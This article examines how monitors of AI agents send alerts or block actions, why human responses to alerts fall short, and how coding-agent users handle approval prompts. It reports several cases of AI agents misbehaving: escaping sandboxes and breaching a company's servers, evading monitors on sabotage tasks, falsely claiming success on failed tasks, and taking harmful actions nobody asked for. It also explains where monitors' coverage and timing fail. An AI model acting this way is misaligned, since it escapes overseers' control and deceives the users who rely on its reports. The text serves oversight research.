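# Alerts from AI agent monitors: why oversight depends on users acting on them, and what user education can do

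## What a monitor of AI agents can do, and what it leaves to people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. An agent asked to repair a failing test might read forty files and change six while the programmer is at lunch, with nobody watching most of the steps. Agents sometimes misread instructions or do things nobody authorised, so developers have begun to run monitors alongside them. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reviews the agent's actions or written reasoning and flags possible problems.

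When a monitor flags a problem, some products stop the agent automatically. Others only send an alert, a message that something may be wrong, and the agent can keep working while the alert goes unanswered. An alert prevents harm only if a person sees it, judges it correctly and acts in time.

That person may be the user, who gave the agent its task and whom the designers expect to supervise it. It may also be an on-call engineer or a security team. "Operator" means anyone whose job is to receive and answer alerts, including the user. One person can hold several of these roles, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out in its framework for human oversight. For example, a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool also overrules it when it is wrong. An intervention is anything the operator does to change the agent's behaviour, whether refusing, pausing, stopping,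 correcting or reversing.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system for the company's internal use, meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the system, inexpensive classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, which causes more false alarms (alerts about actions that were harmless or intended), and it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. After that, an investigating agent can read the whole history. For sensitive workloads, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. Few cases should reach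 that point. SecurityBrief reported in March 2026 that an earlier version had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them set off alerts of moderate severity, and none set off an alert of the highest severity.

### Blocking, asking and alerting

A monitor placed between an agent and its tools can block flagged actions before they run, even when nobody is at the keyboard. Automatic blocking in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way.

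A product can also make the agent send an approval request, which the user must answer before the agent takes an action such as deleting a folder. If the user is away, the agent can't delete the folder in the meantime.

After an alert, the agent keeps working unless someone steps in, whereas it waits if an approval request goes unanswered. By the time the alert appears, the agent has deleted the folder or is about to. The two kinds of message can look alike on a screen, and people often call both "human oversight", but an absent or distracted user, who merely holds up the work when the agent needs approval, leaves a gap in the safeguard when it relies on alerts.

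Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, and oversight, which often consists of detecting and correcting failures. They class anomaly detection that alerts a human as oversight and stress that it prevents nothing until somebody applies a control, so an alert without a working stop button only records what went wrong.

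Designers of agent monitors leave many decisions to people, some of them through alerts, because whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the user meant. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, advises taking people out of security decisions wherever software is likely to decide better. She cites with approval the change in anti-virus programs, which at first asked the user what to do about each virus and later simply quarantined the file. But she also identifies cases where software is not likely to decide better, chiefly those that depend on context a computer does not have. Agents produce such cases constantly. Deleting a database, for example, can be a disaster or a routine chore, and a monitor has to infer from a conversation which one the user meant. A monitor that blocked every deletion would make the agent useless for the routine ones.

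### What OpenAI's API monitoring stops, and what it only reports

OpenAI's API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls its models, mixes these arrangements. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's developer documentation of September 2026, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly in high-stakes situations, such as handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. For the models that the monitor covers, the arrangement a customer gets depends on the type of request their software sends, which they may have chosen for other reasons.

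| How the customer's software calls the model | Monitored? | What can follow a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | The system can block further execution of the conversation |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | An alert, if the customer has set up a webhook; no automatic stop |
| Chat Completions API | No | Nothing from this system, though other safety checks still apply |

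Persisted reasoning, WebSockets and compaction can each carry a conversation over from one request to the next. Persisted reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning, WebSockets hold a connection open, and compaction condenses a long history. When any of them is in use, the system can identify a new request as part of a conversation it has flagged and refuse it. Without them, it presumably has no reliable way to link new requests to that conversation and block them.

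A webhook is an automatic message to a server that the customer runs. OpenAI explicitly warns developers that setting one up does not turn on automatic stopping. A team that configures the webhook, tests it and sees alerts arrive could easily assume that automatic stopping is on too.

OpenAI's accounts of its coverage do not quite agree. *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says monitoring covers "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment. The developer documentation excludes Chat Completions. The customer help page, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, is narrower still, listing only Responses API requests that use one of the three mechanisms. By 18 November, the wording in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was "most internal and external deployment settings". A customer deciding how far to rely on the system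 should probably go by the developer documentation, which is the most specific of these, and check which row of the table applies to its own software.

Even when the system can stop a conversation, it may do so too late. The monitor works asynchronously, which means that the agent does not wait for its verdict. If an agent empties a customer database and the review finishes forty seconds later, the system blocks the agent's next request, but the database stays empty. OpenAI says that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not reverse what has already been done. In the alert, a `request_paused` value of "true" means only that OpenAI registered a block successfully. It does not confirm that execution stopped, so the customer has to check its own records of what the agent's tools did.

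OpenAI's internal figures illustrate the possible delays. In March 2026, according to SecurityBrief, its monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion, and OpenAI still only hoped to check actions before they ran. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a faster case from September. A model in training exploited a fault in the handling of internet addresses to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. Even when the process worked this well, the model had up to 15 minutes on the live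 internet before it was flagged, and few users have a staffed team to respond to alerts.

In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the system sometimes pauses a conversation instead of ending it. The user can then read the findings and, where the product offers the option, let the agent continue. The flag then works much like an approval request, except that it comes after the action that prompted it. In other cases, such as on mobile devices, OpenAI cannot show a detailed explanation and the user cannot resume the chat. A conversation stopped in the API also cannot be resumed.

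### From the alert to the intervention

OpenAI cautions that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. A person has to check whether it did, and if the monitor only sends alerts, that person also has to stop the agent. Cranor's framework, written long before there were AI agents to supervise, addresses this kind of dependence on people. She treated a security warning as a communication to a human receiver, and listed the points at which it can fail to produce the right behaviour. Something may interfere with the warning on the way. The receiver may not notice it, pay attention long enough to take it in, or understand it. People who do understand it may lack the motivation or ability to respond, and those who respond may do it wrongly.

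For an alert from an agent monitor, Cranor's checklist can be reduced to five steps: the monitor detects the harmful action, the alert reaches an operator, and the operator notices it, judges it correctly, and acts in time. These steps are a simplification. Cranor offered her list as a checklist, not as a precise model of how people process information. She deliberately left the relations between its parts vague and allowed that some steps may be skipped or repeated.

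Detection comes before anything in her framework, which starts from the communication. It is also the step that developers of monitors work on hardest, and it is not secure. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to, and that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. (The same tests as a whole showed Astra less inclined than its predecessor to break security restrictions in the first place.)

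With OpenAI's API, delivering an alert depends on several small technical conditions, any of which a busy team can get wrong. The webhook message contains an alert ID but no details, so the customer's software must fetch the alert with a key that belongs to the same project and has the right permission. Some records are missing or incomplete, and requests for them return an error. Alerts for API traffic and alerts for company workspaces in ChatGPT and Codex must be set up separately, and only a workspace's owner can set up the workspace alerts.

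Users may not notice an alert even when it reaches them. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the padlock icon that marked the connection as safe. She remarks that designers easily overlook this kind of failure because the system displayed what it should.

To judge an alert, the operator must decide whether the agent's action was harmful, and the alert may contain little evidence. OpenAI gives the reason as a category description, without a transcript, and leaves the field empty for some requests, including those from customers who have arranged for zero data retention. The operator then has to work out what happened by comparing the agent's recent actions with the task. Expertise helps, but not always. Cranor notes that experts follow complicated instructions better than novices, but are also more likely to second-guess a warning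 and conclude, sometimes wrongly, that the risk is small.

The last step is for the operator to act, which depends on several conditions. According to Gaube and colleagues, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that would address the risk has to be available at that moment. Cranor adds a problem that the design theorist Don Norman called the gulf of evaluation, in which a person carries out an action and cannot tell whether it worked. An operator who reads `request_paused: true` and goes back to other work has this problem. Manheim and Homewood observe that human supervision also fails whenever harm occurs faster than a person can understand and react. If the agent finished an action before the monitor flagged it, the operator cannot stop that action but may still halt the next one or repair the damage.

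### The response gap

Each of the five steps can occur only if the one before it did. The probability that a person stops a harmful action because of an alert is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(delivered | detected) × P(noticed | delivered) × P(judged correctly | noticed) × P(acted on in time | judged correctly)

The vertical bar means "given that". The steps don't need to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

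As an invented example, the five probabilities could be 0.90, 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. None looks alarming on its own, but their product is about 0.29. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the monitor would flag 900, and 855 of those alerts would reach an operator. Operators would notice 684 alerts, judge 479 of them correctly, and stop 287 of the actions in time.

Suppose the developer improves the monitor's detection from 0.90 to 0.99. The product rises to about 0.32. Of every thousand harmful actions, the monitor flags 90 more and people stop 29 more. Even perfect detection would leave the product at 0.32, because the other four factors multiply to 0.319. Raising the last factor from 0.60 to 0.90, with the original monitor, would bring the product to 0.43.

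The response gap is the difference between the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags and the share that people stop because of the flag. In the example it is 0.90 minus 0.29, or about 61 percentage points. With the better monitor it is 67 points. If d is the share detected and r is the product of the other four factors, the gap is d(1 − r), so it grows with d as long as r stays the same. As the monitor improves, people stop more harmful actions, but a developer who publishes only the detection rate will report a figure that is further and further from the protection people get.

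Raising detection may also lower r. One easy way to raise detection is to lower the monitor's threshold for alerts, but this also produces more false alarms. Cranor observed that people take an indicator less seriously after seeing it give false warnings. In the example, raising detection from 0.90 to 0.99 brings no benefit if the share of alerts that operators notice falls from 0.80 to about 0.73.

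Manheim and Homewood proposed a shorter product, coverage × detection × remediation, as a simple measure of supervision for cases where no other quantitative evaluation exists. Their remediation term combines everything after detection into one number, which is easier to measure but does not show where the losses occur. Their coverage term accounts for actions the monitor never examines. If a fifth of an agent's harmful actions happen in unexamined traffic, and the 0.90 holds only for the rest, then overall detection is 0.72 and the share stopped falls to 0.23. Coverage can also be zero. In July 2026, during internal evaluations, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in those evaluations.

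OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from that incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to BusinessToday. The result is encouraging for detection and delivery, although the reconstruction is OpenAI's own and Diario TI found no published independent validation. The replay cannot test the last three factors, because it has no operator who might be asleep, misread the alert, or decide it could wait until morning. Most harmful actions also leave far less than 30 hours to respond.

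The remedies that designers propose work on different factors. A persistent alert, which stays visible, repeats or escalates until someone responds, is meant to make delivery and noticing more likely. User education is aimed mostly at judgement and partly at action, since a person who has never practised stopping an agent may spend the available minutes looking for the control. A forcing function is a design feature that prevents work from continuing until a condition is met, or stops it when the condition fails. The operator no longer has to act faster than the agent if the forcing function makes it wait, and stopping the agent no longer depends on a person noticing, judging and acting if the forcing function stops it outright.

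## Why people stop heeding alerts

When most of the alerts operators investigate are false alarms, they begin to assume that the next one is false too. A message that keeps appearing can also lose its effect through repetition alone, which psychologists call habituation. And when an automated system has worked well for weeks, people check it less. These effects can occur independently, and a remedy for one may make another worse. For instance, reducing false alarms gives operators good reason to trust the monitor, but people who trust a monitor tend to look less at what the agent is doing.

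### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions, which is 9, and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. The operator receives about 109 alerts, of which 9, or 8.3%, are real. The developer could truthfully advertise 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, even though about eleven of every twelve alerts would be false.

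Statisticians call the share of alerts that are real the positive predictive value. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, even a small f produces far more false alerts than real ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that this often happens even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds. In the example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, or one harmless action in 1,100, for half of the alerts to be real.

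Making the agent safer lowers the share of alerts that are real. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would send about 101 alerts, and on average fewer than one would be real. The operator would then have even less reason to read them.

A developer can reduce false alarms by building a better monitor. If it still detected 90% of harmful actions but flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, 47% of alerts would be real. Raising the existing monitor's alert threshold is much easier, but then it also misses more harm. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of detectors, gives a rough estimate of how much more. The estimate assumes that the monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width. The original 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate fix the distance between the curves, and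 the other rows of the table follow from that distance.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 1 | 82% |

Real monitors won't follow these curves exactly, but the same trade-off applies to them. The setting in the middle row produces nine-tenths fewer false alarms but misses two more harmful actions. Whether it is better overall depends on how often the operator acts properly on alerts. If people do so for 20% of real alerts at the looser setting and 60% at the stricter one (both figures are invented), they deal with 1.8 harmful actions at the looser setting and 4.2 at the stricter one.

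People sometimes respond to false alarms by switching the alarm off. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) notes that the general safety alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig was off when the rig blew out in 2010, because nobody wanted false alarms waking the crew at three in the morning. Eleven workers died, and having the alarm off may have added to the death toll.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

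Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

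Probability matching works badly for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who answers a quarter of all alarms also answers only a quarter of the true ones. They make the right choice 62.5% of the time, whereas someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time. In the example above, an operator who matched would answer about 9 of the 109 alerts, and on average fewer than one of those would be real.

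In the first experiment of *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers in a simulated chemical plant. For every student, the system flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another. They let the students practise with the system, then told them exactly how reliable it was.

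By the second block of trials, the group with 10% true alarms responded to only about 16% of its alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% true alarms responded to almost all of theirs. These averages look like probability matching, but individual responses varied widely. In the three groups where no more than half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Another 16 answered some, mostly at a higher rate than matching would predict, and 3 answered nearly all. An average response rate may therefore describe hardly anyone. A security team that answers half of its alerts might consist of people who all answer half, or of some who answer everything and others who ignore nearly all.

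Ignoring most alarms was reasonable in this experiment. Participants lost as many points for missing a fault as for acting on a false alarm, and ignoring alarms left them more time for the arithmetic. With an AI agent, missing a harm is usually far worse than making an unnecessary check. If one alert in twelve is real, and a check always reveals and prevents the harm, checking is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than twelve times as bad as the effort of a check. For example, a five-minute check is worthwhile if the agent's mistake would take more than an hour to fix.

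In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check an alarm by opening a menu and viewing reliable data on the container. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. They ignored almost no alarms. Even where 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Accuracy was lower where most alarms were true, at 82% in the group with 70% true alarms and 87% in the group with 90%, because participants often acted on those alarms without checking. Checking also left less time for arithmetic. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

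In a third experiment, Manzey and colleagues nearly doubled the time each check took, to about 14 seconds, and saw the same pattern. Only 3 of 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload did affect how people responded.

These results suggest that false alarms do much less damage when people can quickly check whether an alert is correct. Users can rarely do that with alerts about AI agents. OpenAI's alerts for API customers come without a transcript, so an operator has to reconstruct what the agent was doing, which can take many minutes. Nobody in these experiments faced a check that took that long or that could leave them unsure whether the alert was correct. The participants were also students working for less than half an hour after practice, and an engineer in the third month of an on-call rota may be less conscientious.

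### Hospital alerts and justified overrides

Hospitals have decades of experience with alerts that people can dismiss. When a doctor enters a prescription, the ordering software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. A later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020), found a similar range, 46% to 96%.

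An override rate alone doesn't show whether operators made mistakes. In the example of the 109 alerts, an operator with perfect judgement would dismiss 100 of them, an override rate of 92%. An operator who dismissed alerts at random could have the same rate and would let through about eight of the nine harmful actions the monitor flagged. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check whether each override was justified.

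Van der Sijs and colleagues concluded that overriding alerts may often be justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending partly on the kind of alert. That range is too wide to support a general claim about whether doctors ignore warnings they should heed.

Doctors can miss most of the important alerts even when most of their overrides are justified. Suppose that doctors override 90 of 100 alerts and that reviewers consider 80% of the overrides appropriate. The doctors should have heeded the other 18. Even if all 10 alerts they accepted were important, they heeded only 10 of 28 important alerts. The approval rates of people who use coding agents need the same scrutiny, since approving a harmless action is not a mistake.

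### Repetition

People often use "alert fatigue" to mean both distrust of inaccurate alerts and habituation to repeated ones. The difference matters because people could become habituated even to accurate alerts. A programmer who sees the same warning about a shell command twenty times in an afternoon may stop reading it, even if it is correct every time. Designers can slow habituation, for example by changing how a warning looks, but that doesn't reduce false alarms.

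Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied the reminders that ordering software showed to primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when a larger share were repeats. But the researchers found no steady decline over time in the response to newly introduced reminders.

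That last finding is evidence against the idea that any alert loses its effect with exposure. Repeated alerts are also less informative, since a clinician who has already considered and rejected a reminder has little reason to consider it again. Apparent habituation may therefore be partly a sensible response to repeated information. This is a reason for agent monitors to group repeated flags about the same behaviour into one alert, as long as the grouping doesn't hide a new problem.

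### Why people check reliable automation less

An operator can also fail because the automation is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on this and described two overlapping problems. Complacency is a failure to check an automated system closely enough. It occurs in experts as well as novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and practice alone did not remove it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or proposes without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing about a problem because the system did not point it out.

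An earlier experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), shows how quickly complacency can develop. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. The effect did not appear when watching for malfunctions was their only task. People usually give an agent a job so that they can work on something else, and complacency appears when attention is divided in this way.

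Later work has mostly supported this account, with some dispute about how general it is. National Academies slides on a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li describe people looking less at a process as automation takes over more of it, and so failing to notice when it goes wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the expected pattern in their own study, but a defender of the meta-analysis attributes this to the study's methods. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of wrong advice from those of missing advice when automation first fails after a run of correct performance.

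That distinction is useful for agents because their users depend on two automated systems at once. The agent can give wrong advice by reporting that it has finished when it hasn't, and the monitor can fail to warn the user about a harmful action. When harm is rare, users can easily come to trust a lack of alerts. In the example with 10,000 actions, the monitor leaves about 9,891 unflagged, and only one of them is harmful. An operator who assumes that an unflagged action is safe will be right 99.99% of the time.

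In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants accepted the system's green lights as long as at least 86% of them were correct, however many false alarms the system also produced. When participants could check the lights, they responded to smaller differences, checking green lights noticeably more often when 93% were correct than when 98% were. But these participants knew how often green lights were wrong, because a buzzer sounded after each mistake in practice and the researchers gave them the figures. If an agent deletes the wrong file and the monitor stays silent, the user may find out weeks later or never, so the monitor's silence seems more reliable to the user than it is.

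More explanation may not help. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 participants solved traffic-route problems with recommendations from an AI system. They behaved more complacently when the system gave reasons than when it gave none. Choosing a route is very different from supervising an agent, but an agent that fluently justifies its work might also make users more complacent.

### CURA: agents that report success after failing

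A user who doesn't want to check every step may rely on the agent's final report. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such reports can be trusted, using an agent built on Qwen3.7-plus. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. It scored above the human reference on average and fully completed 290 tasks. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success. None ended with the agent declaring failure, although it had an explicit way to do so at every step.

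The agent often wrote about its difficulties while working. In one failed run, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning, then reported that the task was done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. Of the agent's 331 claims of success, 267 (81%) were correct. That accuracy is high enough to discourage users from checking, but the 64 false claims are enough to cause harm if users accept them all.

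Past success is also a weaker guide with agents than with most machines. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They identified two weaknesses as most in need of research: how consistently agents behave when they repeat a task, and how well their confidence indicates when they will fail.

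CURA is an alarm system that ignores the agent's final report and watches how it works. At each step, the software computes a risk score S from signals such as the amount of text the agent produces, phrases like "not working", and how unusual the latest action and screen look compared with successful runs. It then updates a running total W:

W(now) = max(0, W(before) + S − 0.5)

One odd step raises the total a little, and normal steps bring it back down. A long unproductive stretch pushes it over a threshold and triggers the alarm. Because the total can't fall below zero, an hour of smooth work doesn't delay a later alarm. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, so they could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate would stay under a chosen limit, but they had no such guarantee about how often the alarm would catch real problems.

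The table gives the results for three limits. The numbers of alarms follow from the paper's percentages and its 290 successes and 71 failures.

| Chosen limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% (7 runs) | 28% (20 runs) | 27 | 74% |
| 10% | 6.6% (19 runs) | 42% (30 runs) | 49 | 61% |
| 20% | 15.9% (46 runs) | 61% (43 runs) | 89 | 48% |

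In a stricter test, with runs held out from the calibration, detection was three to five points lower.

These false-alarm rates are per run, whereas the 1% in the earlier example was per action. The agent took about 19 actions per run. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, about 17% of runs of that length would have at least one false alarm. A rate of 1% per action is therefore close to CURA's loosest setting.

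A much larger share of alarms were real in the table than in the example (8.3%), largely because a fifth of the runs in the table failed. If only 1 run in 100 failed and CURA's middle setting performed as before, it would flag about 4 failures and 65 successes in 1,000 runs, so about 6% of its alarms would be real. An operator who spent five minutes on each alarm would work for almost six hours to find four failures, and would miss the other six. "Failure" here means only that the agent did not fully complete the task. Most failures do no harm, so a team that cared only about harmful ones would find even fewer alarms worth its time.

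Security teams already face loads like this. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. It adds that reviewing an agent's decisions takes knowledge of the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. In a bank, for example, the reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's treatment of a new client was a defensible judgement or discrimination.

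A second AI model can respond to some alerts in the user's place. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with a stronger model ready to correct the agent when the alarm went off. It intervened in 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 tasks now succeeded. A model doesn't get tired of false alarms, but they can still cause tasks to fail. The researchers used the same arrangement to rerun the 46 successful tasks that the loosest setting had flagged, and only 38 succeeded again. Some of the other eight may have failed by chance, since an agent doesn't do the same thing on every attempt.

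Operators would also have to keep the threshold up to date. When the researchers switched to a stronger planning model without recalibrating, the false-alarm rate tripled. A team that upgraded its agent could see the same increase without having changed any of its own settings.

CURA works best on failures where the agent visibly struggles. At the middle setting, it flagged 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, but only 22% on browser tasks and none on tasks with documents or the media player. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, showed little sign of trouble and confidently reported success. The user would have seen that report, with no alert, from an agent that was usually right.

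## What users of coding agents do when asked to approve an action

Studies of how people answer approval requests show how well users judge an agent's action when they are certain to see the request. Claude Code used to request approval by default before running commands or changing files. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing these requests with automatic checks.

### Anthropic's test with a planted command

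Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers did coding work with the agent in a study environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

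Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other values in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
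|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check because they mostly didn't catch what the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

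Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the fall, but so could selection, because someone who approves everything quickly will reach a fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one. Anthropic does not say whether it planted the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late in a session.

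With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear how closely the testers' behaviour resembles that of engineers at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have approved destructive commands because nothing in the disposable environment was worth protecting, which would make the result too pessimistic. But they also knew that someone was assessing them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is unclear too, since Anthropic's text describes them as "professional testers" and the chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes them as "paid developers".

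Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. It published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, and did not report how often testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands in the same sessions. Without those rates, the 89% figure is hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked nine in ten commands at random would match it. Such indiscriminate blocking is unlikely, because an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. But that post also reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

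The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier. A user's main advantage over software is knowing what they meant, and that knowledge helps little when a command is "clearly dangerous". In most of the earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

These doubts affect the size of the gap more than its direction. If engineers on their own projects rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about six in ten.

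### Approval habits in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% given in the earlier post. As with doctors' overrides of drug warnings, a high rate alone does not show carelessness. Many refusals may also be unrelated to danger, because users may just want the agent to do something different.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands, and there is some support for that. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers begin overseeing coding agents as early as configuration and planning. A plan also arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a command prompt may interrupt other work.

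However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Suppose a plan bundles 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as the refusal rate for single commands. If the objections are independent, the user has about a 39% chance of rejecting the plan (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they read each part no more carefully than a single command. Users can also reject a plan simply to ask for a revision. An experimenter could test whether users read plans more carefully by planting a known flaw in plans, as Anthropic did with commands, and counting how many users object to it.

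Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users had not already turned off.

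Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% for auto mode sessions.

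This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Engineers who work on production systems may keep manual approval on because mistakes there can do serious damage, and their sessions would then contain serious harm more often, however well they reviewed each command. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 50 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged all of those, for a total of 794 flagged sessions in manual mode and 2,083 in auto mode, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe.

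### What independent studies of approval find

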